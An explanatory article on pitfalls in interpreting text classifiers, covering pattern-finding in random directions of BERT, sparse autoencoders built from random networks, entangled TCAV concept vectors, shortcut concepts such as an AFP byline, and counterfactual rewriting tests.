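In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a pattern clearly shared by the ten top-ranked passages for a concept vector or feature is an unreliable guide to its meaning, though readers usually treat it as the meaning. They tested the standard BERT model without training it as a classifier.

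They represented each sentence by the final vector of its classification token. This vector has 768 numbers, and they examined individual positions in it, which they call neurons. Ranking sentences by one neuron is the same as ranking them by presence along a concept vector with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere.

The top sentences for neuron 221 of the same model showed a different pattern in each of three text collections. In 164,246 questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which suggests that the neuron detects song titles. In 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, they reported dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In 198,085 sentences from novels, they described people taking out objects, as in "Pilcher took a walkie-talkie out of his coat". Someone who read only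 one collection would have found a clear label for the neuron that either of the other two contradicted.

### How often readers find a pattern

To see whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two readers examine sets of ten sentences, each set drawn from one of these three collections or from a larger sample of Wikipedia. Each set held either the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten picked at random. A random direction mixes all 768 positions in arbitrary proportions, so there is no reason to expect it to stand for anything. The readers noted any property the sentences in a set shared, including wording and length. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not how the researchers had selected them.

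| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both readers found a pattern | Neither did | Readers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

When readers found a pattern, the similarity was real and covered about 6.8 of the ten sentences in the neuron sets and 5.1 in the random sets. But random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is not evidence that a direction has a special role in the model. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in rates between neurons and random directions runs from about −22 to +19 percentage points.

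Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the collections, after merging equivalent ones. This average probably comes from few neurons. The 25 neuron sets cover all four collections, so if the readers saw every neuron in each collection, they saw only about six neurons. A single set can also contain more than one pattern, and some readers found patterns much more readily than others: one reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

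### Why the top passages for any direction look alike

Besides errors by readers, the study proposes two causes: each collection fills its own region of the representation space, and sentences with similar content lie close together. In support of the first, a linear classifier could tell the four collections apart with high accuracy from the sentence vectors alone.

A toy example with two numbers per sentence shows how these facts combine. The Quora questions form three clusters, with songs at (4, 1), mathematics at (−3, 3) and jobs at (−1, −4). The Wikipedia sentences also form three, with wars at (3, −1), animals at (0, 3) and towns at (−3, 0). Along the direction (1, 0), songs rank first among the questions, with a presence of 4, and wars rank first in Wikipedia, with 3. Along (0.6, 0.8), songs still rank first among the questions, with 3.2, but animals now rank first in Wikipedia, with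 2.4.

For any direction, some cluster of sentences lies furthest along it, and if that cluster has at least ten sentences, the top ten will share a topic. Someone reading the Quora questions would label both directions "songs", although neither is particularly connected with songs.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this account by comparing how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours in the whole collection. If a pattern comes from a cluster, the two sets of similarities should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one, a statistically significant difference. The difference fits the account, but both values are tiny, so they only weakly support the study's conclusion that the patterns arise primarily from such clusters.

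The same sentences also appeared for different neurons. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared in 56 lists. An analyst who finds the same letter at the top for "threat", "sarcasm" and "legal language" should suspect that the letter is just unusual. The conflicting patterns persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences, so outliers do not explain the whole effect.

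### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can represent a concept:

- A *global concept* has a direction along which texts containing it become more common, whatever the starting point.
- A *dataset-level concept* has such a direction only within the region that one collection occupies.
- A *local concept* is a cluster with no direction of its own. Sentences about mathematics may lie close together without becoming steadily more common along any line.

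To look for directions of the first two kinds, they used single tokens as stand-ins for concepts. They sorted a collection by a neuron's value, cut it into five equal groups, and checked whether a token's frequency rose at every step or fell at every step. If the groups were in random order, a token would pass with a probability of 2/5!, or 1.7%. They tested 915 tokens that were common in all four collections.

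Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs passed the test. Only 0.8% rose in all four collections, and another 0.8% fell in all four. If the collections were unrelated, the single-collection rates would give a combined total of about 0.06%, so the observed 1.6% is good evidence that global directions exist. But most trends in one collection did not hold in the others. The tokens with the most trends were mostly punctuation and grammatical words, such as the quotation mark, "can" and "is". The test required tokens to be common in every collection, which favours such words, so it cannot show how often topics like "threat" have global directions.

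A dataset-level concept can be enough to explain a classifier. If a company's classifier only receives complaint letters, a vector that finds threats in those letters is sufficient. The analyst should then describe the concept as "threats in complaint letters" and not assume that the vector would find threats in chat messages.

The study used BERT before any training on a classification task. Such training moves texts with different labels further apart in the last layer, so the top passages for many directions there probably come from a single class. Ten abusive messages at the top of a list might therefore be unremarkable in an abuse classifier. The base rate of 82% may not apply to such a model, so an analyst would have to measure it again.

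### Features from random networks

Sparse autoencoder features may be no safer than single neurons, even though training chooses their directions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examined features from networks that had learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, and trained autoencoders on the resulting representations.

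For 100 features per autoencoder, a language model wrote a label based on the top-activating examples. It then used the label to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest Pythia model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, and the scores fell to near chance.

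The control suggests why random networks do so well. In a network with fixed random weights, the word "stadium" starts from the same vector each time and passes through the same calculations, so its representations remain recognisable. An autoencoder can find a direction for them, and the top passages will all contain "stadium". To measure how far a feature depends on particular tokens, Heap and colleagues used the entropy

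$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation, in its top examples, that falls on token $t$. With logarithms to base 2, a feature active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3.

Entropy was generally low for the random networks, while for trained networks it rose from layer to layer. The trained networks' features were therefore less tied to single words, a difference that did not show up in the label scores. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average label score cannot establish that autoencoders find something meaningful in trained models, though they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing meaningful there.

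### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. One baseline fixed the feature directions at random values. Another let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The last fixed the encoder weights, which determine what activates each feature, at random values and learned only the activation threshold and the directions.

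The table gives average results over three training runs for one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B. Reconstruction is the share of variation in the representations that the autoencoder reproduces. Detection is the accuracy of the single best feature at recognising a concept such as sentiment or a news topic (guessing scores 0.5). Editing measures whether changing feature values can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering other facts about it.

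| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model label 200 features of each autoencoder, using up to 15 top-activating texts per feature. A second model used each label to predict which of 100 further texts activated the feature. Half of these texts activated it, at varying strengths. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one kept near its random start. Labels for the partly random autoencoders included abstract ideas, such as words for kindness and other good qualities in people.

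Their summary that random baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong. It uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on all of them. Across the models and layers tested, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for detection and 20 of 30 for editing.

The baseline with the best label score is also less random than it sounds. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ in a direction chosen by training. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 is large enough to reflect substantial learning. Training could also change the encoder freely.

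The fixed encoder is a better baseline for someone reading passages, because each of its features responds to texts along a random direction, much as in the BERT study. About 30% of its features had labels that predicted activation with accuracy above 0.7. The two studies used different models and text lengths, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a pattern among a random direction's top passages is much easier to find than a label that also holds for weaker activations and inactive texts.

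### What defenders of autoencoders reply

Researchers responded to the random-network result on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter blamed the evaluation methods and expected a closer look to show that features from random networks are much worse. Another pointed out that features tied to a single token are the easiest to label, and that all three sampled features from random networks in the paper's appendix were single-token features. Anthropic had also tried random weights in 2023 and could make little sense of the features that were not tied to single tokens.

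The entropy measurements support this reply. It works less well against the results of Korznikov and colleagues, who used a trained language model and whose partly random autoencoders had some abstract labels. Another defence is that features carry meaning in groups rather than individually. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by using the best five features together to detect concepts, and the fully trained autoencoders beat the best baseline by only 3% to 8%. This defence also would not help an analyst who prints passages for one feature and names it.

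A small gap between trained and random autoencoders may be due as much to the benchmarks as to the features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the collection of tests from which Korznikov and colleagues took their detection and editing measures. Chanin advises against using two of its other measures at all and finds the rest noisy and weak at separating better autoencoders from worse ones. Korznikov and colleagues themselves present their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of autoencoders in general.

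### A check that can fail

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. They discuss a method in which one language model describes a representation in English and another tries to rebuild it from the description, with a close match counting as success. But a description can be wrong about what the representation does and still identify it well enough for the second model to rebuild it, so this check cannot expose the error.

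Looking for a pattern among the top ten passages has a similar weakness, and the BERT study gives an idea of its size. If every direction that stands for a concept produces a pattern, and 82% of random directions do too, then finding a pattern multiplies the odds that the direction is meaningful by 1/0.82, or about 1.2. An analyst who had put the probability that the direction is meaningful at 50% should raise it only to 55%.

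A more demanding check would be to write down the label and then look for the same pattern in a second collection. If 80% of meaningful directions and 5% of random ones pass, a pass multiplies the odds that a direction is meaningful by 16, which raises the analyst's probability from 50% to 94%. These rates are made up, but an analyst can estimate the rate for random directions by putting some through the same check.

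### Three controls for reading passages

To test a label, the analyst can assign and record it using a direction's top passages in one collection, then read that direction's top passages in another. For complaint letters, the second collection could be letters from another company or messages from a chat service. A label that fails there may still hold for the original letters. Splitting one collection into halves is a weaker check. It can expose a pattern that the reader saw by chance, but a dataset-level concept would pass because both halves come from the same region.

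Another option is to search a mixed collection. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) did this for neurons that promote a particular next word, using a large corpus of code, books, academic writing and other material. All 50 of their sets of top prompts included texts from at least two of the corpus's component collections, and 46 included texts from three or more. A pattern across such varied texts is more convincing than one within a single collection. However, Neo and colleagues acknowledge that one type of text could still supply the whole list. In the toy example, songs at 4 would push wars at 3 out of a combined top ten. Making a separate list for each collection avoids this.

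The analyst also ranks the same passages along random directions and reads those lists. The simplest way to create a random direction is to draw each number from a normal distribution. Korznikov and colleagues also drew vectors with the same covariance as the real representations, which makes them point more often in directions along which texts differ. For a concept vector, the significance tests described earlier already produce vectors trained on random texts, so printing their top passages takes almost no extra work. For sparse autoencoder features, a stricter baseline that requires more computation is an autoencoder trained on a copy of the classifier with random weights.

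Readers should rate the passages blind, without knowing which set belongs to the concept. An analyst could show them the concept's top ten passages and the top tens of 19 random directions, with the sets in random order, and ask them to rate how well each set fits the label "threat". If the concept's direction were no better than the random ones, its set would have a 1 in 20 chance of receiving the highest rating. With $m$ random directions, the chance is $1/(m+1)$, so 19 is the smallest number that can give a result at the 5% level.

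An analyst testing a feature should write the label from one half of the collection and test it on the other half, because a label needs checking on passages other than those that suggested it. Adding a few sets of random passages shows how readily each reader sees patterns. The readers in the BERT study knew which collection the passages came from, which may have led them to expect certain topics, so analysts should also hide the collection's identity where the texts allow it.

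### Vectors learned from chosen examples

A vector learned from concept examples is less prone to this problem, because the analyst names the concept before reading any passages. The top passages can then contradict the name, as when a vector for CEOs returned pinstripes. A match is also stronger evidence than a pattern noticed afterward. If 82% of random directions show some pattern, and those patterns are spread evenly over 40 topics, only about 2% of random directions would show the topic the analyst had named.

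This advantage depends on readers counting only passages that fit the concept's name. Someone who expects threats may count letters that are merely angry, and someone who expects executives may count mentions of pinstripes. Blind reading, in which readers don't know which concept to expect, guards against both errors. Agreement can also look better than it is when the concept examples all come from one cluster of letters, because they will bring up passages that share their topic and style as well as the intended concept.

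The concept may also be dataset-level without the analyst knowing. Bolukbasi and colleagues warn that using concept directions to measure or reduce bias in sentence models could have unintended effects unless researchers validate the directions on several datasets. They tested only single neurons and random directions, so the warning is a reasonable inference for learned vectors.

An analyst who has named a concept in advance can test it by collecting labelled threats and non-threats from a second source. The analyst can then measure the share of threat and non-threat pairs in which the threat has the higher presence. A share of 0.5 means the vector does not distinguish them. If the share is 0.95 for complaint letters and 0.55 for chat messages, the vector represents threats in the letters but is almost useless for identifying threats in chat, even if the top chat messages share a clear pattern.

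## Passages that score high for the wrong reason

A *spurious passage* scores high on a concept because of something other than that concept. The concept vector may have learned something that often accompanies the concept. The vector may be sound while the classifier relies on an accidental pattern in its training data. Or the passage may be an artefact of data collection or formatting. An analyst needs to know which of these happened, because a faulty vector needs better concept examples, whereas a faulty classifier needs retraining. The cause also determines whether to keep the concept's reported importance, withdraw it or rename the concept.

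### A vector that has learned a correlate

When two concepts often occur together, a vector trained to represent one tends to point partly towards the other. *Explaining Explainability* calls this *entanglement* and demonstrates it on Elements, a collection of computer-generated images. Each image contains four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. The researchers define the classes, so they know which concepts should matter to each. The class "striped triangles", for example, depends on stripes and triangles but not on colour.

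In the original images, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In a network trained on these images, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores for striped triangles across several layers. The researchers then trained a second network on altered images in which triangles were the only red shapes. This time "red" also scored high, although colour was still irrelevant to the class.

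Much of this comes from the concept examples. The images that defined "red" contained only red objects, in shapes that occur in the dataset. After the alteration, all of those objects were triangles, so the "red" vector pointed partly towards "triangle". The cosine similarity between the two vectors was only slightly positive, but the TCAV score depends only on the sign of the sensitivity in each image. Suppose the similarity is 0.3 and the rest of the "red" vector has no effect on the network's output. The sensitivity to "red" is then 0.3 times the sensitivity to "triangle" in every image, so the signs always match and the two concepts get the same TCAV score.

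The researchers think it unlikely that the network used colour, because it recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. This shows that it could recognise striped triangles without relying on red, since many of them were presumably blue or green. But every red object was a triangle, so the network could also have used red as extra evidence for a triangle without making any mistakes. A red striped square would be a better test.

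Concepts that exclude each other cause a related problem. Their vectors often had negative similarity, so the "red" vector also partly meant "not blue" and "not green". In a news classifier, a "sport" vector might partly mean "not politics", and a passage could then rank high for what it lacks. Someone looking for what the top passages share would have trouble spotting that absence.

Passages expose a faulty vector when they contain the concept or its correlate but not both. If blue triangles rank above blue squares for "red", the vector has learned something about shape. The pinstripes that ranked high for "CEO" were the same kind of evidence.

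The analyst should withdraw the importance score in such a case. *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out that methods which examine one concept at a time credit both correlated concepts with whatever they share, so a concept the model never used can look important. Renaming the score "triangle" isn't much safer, because the "red" vector still points mostly towards something other than "triangle" and the new name would also be wrong.

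### Better concept examples and contrasts

An analyst can fix this by relearning the vector from examples that separate the concept from its correlate. PAIR's hypothetical "music" vector, for example, is built from glowing film-review sentences. Suppose the first number in a representation measures music and the second measures praise. The concept examples average (1, 1) and random sentences average (0, 0), so subtracting the means gives a vector of (1, 1), half of which is praise. If the analyst replaces the random sentences with glowing ones that don't mention music, their average is (0, 1), and subtracting it cancels the praise and leaves (1, 0).

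The choice of contrast set can also cause a concept vector to pick up a correlated feature. *Explaining Explainability* describes a network trained to detect melanoma in skin images, with vectors built for medical concepts such as regular and irregular vascular structures. With random images as the contrast set, the linear classifiers used to build the vectors were only 50% to 65% accurate. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% with images that had no vascular structures, but the vector for regular structures was now more similar to the one for irregular structures than to any other, despite their opposed meanings. The paper suggests that because the two vectors shared a contrast set, both had probably learned to detect the presence of any vascular structures, and that contrasting regular structures directly with irregular ones would have avoided this. It concludes that neither contrast set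 produced medical concept vectors with meaningful TCAV scores.

Concepts found in only one class are especially hard to isolate. Marmello's master's thesis, *Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models* (2025), tested TCAV on a RoBERTa classifier that identifies programming languages. In one version of the method, the concept "PHP function declarations" scored close to 1 for the PHP class at every layer. Marmello notes that the concept vector may simply distinguish PHP from the other languages. PHP code without function declarations would be a better contrast.

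Finding enough suitable texts can be laborious. Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, partly automated the search with Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. The user chooses a meaning, for example whether "house" is a building or a genre of music, and the system collects sentences from the matching articles. This works better for topics than for acts such as threats. Encyclopedia articles about threats describe them but seldom contain any, so a vector trained on their sentences would represent discussion of threats rather than the threats made in complaint letters.

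Tětková and colleagues also drew the random contrast sentences ten times and compared the resulting vectors. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.59 for "sport" in BERT to 0.86 for "motor vehicle" in RoBERTa. They describe this as high robustness, but a similarity of 0.59 corresponds to an angle of 54 degrees. In an image model, vectors for the same concept from two image collections had similarities of 0.15 to 0.35 before fine-tuning, compared with 0.7 to 0.85 when only the contrast images changed. Taking concept examples from two sources is therefore a useful precaution, since a feature that correlates with the concept in one source may be absent from the other.

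An analyst can also correct the vectors after training. In a collection of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties both appear mostly on men, so their vectors are similar. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts such vectors until they are at right angles while keeping each one pointed towards its own concept. In its tests, removing a concept with the adjusted vectors disturbed correlated concepts less than removing it with the original ones. The method works only for correlates that someone has named, so an analyst who hasn't noticed the praise in the music examples has no reason to separate praise from music.

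### The AFP byline

A passage can also look spurious when the concept direction works as it should for the classifier. Le Bail and colleagues describe a news story about Lithuania beating the United States 94–90 in Olympic basketball. Its correct label is sport, but a classifier built on the language model Pythia-1B labelled it world news. ClassifSAE, their sparse autoencoder for classifiers, found three active concepts in the story, two associated with sport and one with world events.

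They then used integrated gradients to trace each concept's activation back to individual words. The world-events concept responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the byline of the news agency Agence France-Presse, probably because it often appears on world news. They concluded that the concept's high activation led the classifier to the wrong label.

The word attributions support the link from the byline to the concept, although Le Bail and colleagues acknowledge that these are noisy. They report no test of the link from the concept to the label, such as switching the concept off for this story. The story's wording might also have contributed, since a sentence saying one country "defeated" another resembles war reporting. Their account is still the most likely, and rerunning the classifier without the byline would test it.

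If that is right, the concept did influence the decision, and only its name is wrong. A basketball story among the passages for "world events" is therefore not a reason to dismiss the importance score. "World news or an AFP byline" would be a more accurate name. Le Bail and colleagues label the concepts they display by giving GPT-4 the 20 sentences that activate each one most strongly. If most of those were AFP reports on world events, GPT-4 would naturally describe their subject and overlook the byline.

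Misclassified passages are the best place to look for this fault. In an AFP report about an election, the byline and the subject both favour world news, so the analyst can't tell which one the classifier used. The AFP basketball story misclassified as world news separates the two, because only its byline favours that label. To rename the concept, the analyst can compare how strongly it activates on sport and world stories, with and without the byline. If it activates on AFP stories on any subject but not on world news from other agencies, the name should mention only the byline.

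Better concept examples would not stop the classifier from responding to the byline. Whoever maintains the classifier could remove bylines from the training stories, or add AFP stories about sport to them, and then retrain it. Removing bylines only from incoming stories is quicker, but the classifier may have learned too little about the difference between sport and world news.

### Concepts as shortcuts

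The training data can also accidentally link a label to a whole concept, which has no fixed wording to remove. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of this problem. The researchers chose concepts that should not affect a text's label, such as music in film reviews and food in restaurant reviews. For most datasets, they used GPT-3.5 to mark which texts contained each concept. On one concept that people had already labelled, GPT-3.5 matched the human labels 90.4% of the time.

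For a classifier with a positive and a negative class, they measured reliance on concept $C$ as

$$\text{Bias@}C = \Delta_{\text{pos}} - \Delta_{\text{neg}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{pos}}$ is the accuracy on positive texts that contain the concept minus the accuracy on positive texts that don't, and $\Delta_{\text{neg}}$ is the same difference for negative texts. Suppose mentions of music raise accuracy on positive reviews from 90% to 95% and lower it on negative reviews from 90% to 83%. The bias is then 5 − (−7) = 12 points.

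For a classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the bias for "music" was 12.07 points. Overall accuracy differed little, at 88.93% for reviews that mention music and 91.55% for the rest, because gains on positive reviews offset losses on negative ones. However, the measure compares different reviews, not the same review with and without music. Negative reviews that mention music may be harder to classify because they often praise the soundtrack of an otherwise bad film, which could account for some of the 12 points.

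Retraining gives stronger evidence, because the test texts stay the same. Zhou and colleagues removed the restaurant reviews that mentioned food but weren't positive, then retrained the classifier. The bias for "food" rose from −0.71 to 14.94 points. In another dataset, they removed the reviews that mentioned service but weren't negative, and the bias for "service" fell from 2.44 to −3.85. Classifiers can evidently learn such shortcuts from the mix of labels. The effect isn't entirely consistent, since the bias for "music" fell to 8.25 when every training review that mentioned music was positive.

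They tried three ways to repair the training data, using eight concepts that had a bias of more than one point. The middle column gives the average absolute bias.

| Training data | Eight concepts | "Music" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9 | 12.07 |
| Ten associated words masked per concept | 4.4 | 8.28 |
| Texts removed to balance the labels | 3.4 | 7.71 |
| Generated texts added to balance the labels | 2.7 | 4.05 |

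GPT-3.5 generated new texts by inserting the concept into existing ones without changing the sentiment. For example, it added a sentence about a small café with limited choices to a disappointed review of a zoo. This method worked best on average and slightly improved accuracy on texts containing the concept, but for "style" in shoe reviews it reduced the bias only from 11.56 to 9.16. Masking words did little because people can mention music in many ways. Masking should work better for an AFP byline, which is always the same few characters.

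Researchers have since tried other remedies. *CoBA* (2025) uses a language model to break texts into short factual statements and rebuild more varied training texts from them, while *CURE* (2025) tries to remove conceptual shortcuts from the model's representations. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization, which trains a classifier to rely on patterns that hold across several groups of texts. If AFP mostly covered world news in one year and mostly sport in another, this training should discourage the classifier from using the byline. In their controlled tests, classifiers trained this way avoided shortcuts even when the groups differed little.

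A classifier may not use a pattern even if it is strongly associated with a label in the training data. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for shortcuts in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a classifier decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It selected ten suspicious patterns and edited each one out of the texts to see whether the prediction changed. Six patterns affected both BERT and RoBERTa, and three affected only BERT.

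When a classifier does use a concept as a shortcut, the analyst should keep the concept's reported importance. If "music" pushes reviews towards the positive class, a high score for "music" is correct and useful as a warning about the classifier.

### A faulty vector or a faulty classifier

In the "music" example, an analyst could easily confuse a faulty vector with a faulty classifier. "Music" could score high because the vector partly represents praise, as in PAIR's example, or because the classifier treats music as a sign of a good review, as the one Zhou and colleagues studied may do. Glowing reviews that mention music could top the list in either case, so the analyst would need other kinds of review to tell the two explanations apart.

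| Review | If the vector has learned praise | If the classifier uses music |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the film and mentions music | High presence of "music" | High presence of "music" |
| Praises the film, no music | High presence | Low presence |
| Criticises the film, mentions music neutrally | Low presence | High presence, and the review looks too positive to the classifier |

If both faults occur together, repairing the vector comes first, because its score can't measure how much the classifier relies on music until the vector represents music.

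### Artefacts of formatting and collection

Some spurious passages come from the analyst's procedure. TCAV needs representations of equal length, which is simple when each text has one vector but harder when the analyst uses a vector for every token. Marmello tried padding short code snippets with empty tokens up to the maximum length, but this concentrated the information about the concept at the start, so the concept vector partly represented position. Another version cut every text to the length of the longest concept example, which discarded any later mention of the concept. A third averaged the token vectors, which removes position but can blur the concept.

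Marmello then listed the tokens with the highest sensitivity to the concept "comment". The top five included a full stop and the marker that ends a text, and none came from a comment. For another concept, the top five at the last layer were all the classification token, because the classifier uses only that token from that layer. Marmello takes such lists as evidence that TCAV doesn't suit language models. But sensitivity can be high where the concept is absent, so even a sound vector could rank a full stop first. Ranking the tokens by how strongly the concept was present would have been a fairer test of the vector.

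Duplicate passages can change the TCAV score. Suppose 40 of 100 news passages are copies of one agency story with positive sensitivity, and 24 of the other 60 also have positive sensitivity. The score is then 0.64. Counting the copied story once leaves 61 passages, 25 of them positive, and the score falls to 0.41. The concept seemed to push towards the class mostly because one story was repeated.

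Boilerplate, such as a standard legal footer, can similarly raise a concept's mean contribution. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 complaint letters a real threat contributes 4 to the concept "threat", in 300 others a legal footer contributes 1, and the rest contribute nothing. The mean contribution is 0.5, of which the footer supplies 0.3.

When passages score high because of an artefact, several of the top ones share a long string of words, or the strongest activation falls on punctuation or always at the same position. The analyst can fix this by cleaning the collection, recomputing the score and withdrawing the old one. If the score barely changes, the analyst can keep the original conclusion and replace only the passages.

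Cleaning can also hide a real fault. The AFP byline looks like boilerplate, and an analyst might delete it from the evaluation stories before computing anything. The importance score would then describe the classifier's behavior on stories without bylines, but in normal use the classifier would still mislabel basketball reports. The analyst should keep any text that the classifier receives in normal use. If the footer arrives with every customer's letter, its contribution of 0.3 is part of how the classifier behaves, and the analyst should report it as the effect of the footer. If someone added the footer while exporting the letters for analysis, the analyst should remove it. Likewise, when hundreds of customers send the same template letter, every copy should count, because the classifier makes a separate decision on each one.

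### When the correlate is always present

None of these comparisons is possible if the concept and its correlate always occur together. *Explaining Explainability* includes such a case, a third version of Elements in which every red object is a triangle and every triangle is red. The "red" and "triangle" vectors became almost as similar to each other as repeated vectors for the same concept. There were no blue triangles to use for contrast, and the network did not need to represent the two concepts separately.

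For a text version, suppose every threatening letter in a collection also contains the legal phrase "without prejudice", and no other letter does. Let $t$ be the strength of the threat in a letter and $u$ the strength of the legal phrasing. The presence of the supposed "threat" concept is then

$$a = \alpha t + \beta u$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how far the vector represents each. If $t$ and $u$ are equal in every letter, the presence is $(\alpha + \beta)t$. A vector that represents only threats ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) and one that represents only legal phrasing ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$) give every letter the same score and produce the same ranking. An analyst who thought the two explanations equally likely before reading the letters should still think so after reading all of them.

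Concepts in real text are rarely perfectly correlated. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that linear classifiers identified concepts consistently until the correlation between two concepts in the training data passed 0.5, and then got worse. One specialised type of autoencoder kept working even at a correlation of 1. A better method may therefore find the right direction, but a reader still needs passages that contain one concept without the other to confirm it.

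Such passages can be too rare to find by chance. If one threatening letter in 1,000 lacks the legal phrase, an analyst who reads 100 random threatening letters has a 10% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, the analyst would have to read about 3,000. Searching for threats without the phrase, or for the phrase in harmless letters, is much quicker.

*UNMASK* found that word overlap is a common correlate in real text. The two sentences share more than two words in 88.5% of the MNLI training examples. Ten random examples would all have this overlap 29% of the time, and a reader would probably not mention it because it is so ordinary. Yet when the overlap was edited out, the predicted probability that the first sentence implies the second fell by 15 percentage points on average.

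For the letters, the analyst can keep the importance score only for the combination, under a name such as "threats with legal phrasing". That may be enough if future letters always contain both. If customers start making threats without the legal phrasing, the classifier may miss them, and the analyst could not have learned this from the old letters. To find out in advance, the analyst has to write or edit letters so that they contain only one of the two.

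## Testing whether the concept changes the prediction

A passage can contain a concept that made no difference to its label. Suppose a classifier labels a complaint letter urgent, and the letter contains a threat of legal action under the subject line "URGENT". The subject line alone might have produced that label, even though a reader would credit the threat. To find out whether the threat mattered, an analyst has to remove it and run the classifier again.

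### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a reader and *faithful* if it matches what the model does. Suppose the classifier still labels the letter urgent when the threat is removed, but not when the subject line is removed. Then "It threatens legal action" is plausible but unfaithful, while "It has URGENT in the subject line" is faithful, though a manager might find it hard to believe. Reading the passages tests only whether an explanation is plausible.

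In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) tested whether the concepts that language models mention when explaining their answers affect those answers. They had several models classify news stories and legal clauses and explain each label, then used another language model to list the concepts in each explanation. They subtracted each concept's vector from the classifying model's representation, at increasing strength, and checked whether the probability of the chosen label changed steadily. On correctly labelled legal clauses, an average of 53% of the concepts in Gemma-2 27B's explanations passed this test, compared with 95% for Mistral 7B.

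These figures show only whether a concept has an effect, not how large it is. The models' outputs contain no random noise, so a tiny but consistent change can pass the significance test. The published formula counts a concept as important when subtracting it raises the label's probability. This is the opposite of what one would expect and may be a notation error.

### Rewriting the passage

The most direct test is to rewrite the passage to remove the concept and change nothing else. A second reader checks that the edit did only that, and the analyst runs the classifier on both versions. The difference between the two class scores is the concept's effect. This test needs no concept vector, so a faulty vector cannot distort it.

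The test assumes that the analyst can change the concept alone. If the analyst replaces "I will burn down your shop" with "I will visit your shop", the threat disappears, but so does the only mention of fire. The test also assumes that the new text resembles what the classifier normally receives. Deleting a sentence can leave a pronoun that refers to nothing, and the classifier may respond to the broken text or to its shorter length.

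In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to change what each said about the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same. An editor might change praise for the food to criticism, or remove any opinion of it. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people checked each text for each aspect, and in 99% of the edits the majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

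That check doesn't guarantee that nothing else changed. One pair in the collection consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The first counts as negative about ambiance and the second as saying nothing about it. But the editor reversed the verdict on the whole visit, so the difference between the readers' overall ratings, one star and five stars, can't be attributed just to removing a complaint about ambiance.

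Different editors can also carry out the same instruction differently. Abraham and colleagues had two separate edits for each of 176 combinations of review and instruction. In most of these pairs, the two edits' overall ratings were within one star of each other. A one-star difference is tolerable in an average over many reviews, but it is a large error for a single passage.

When edits changed the food from bad to good, a BERT classifier's predicted rating rose by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in readers' ratings. The same change for service raised the classifier's rating by 1.42 stars and readers' ratings by 0.98, so the classifier apparently gave service more weight than people did.

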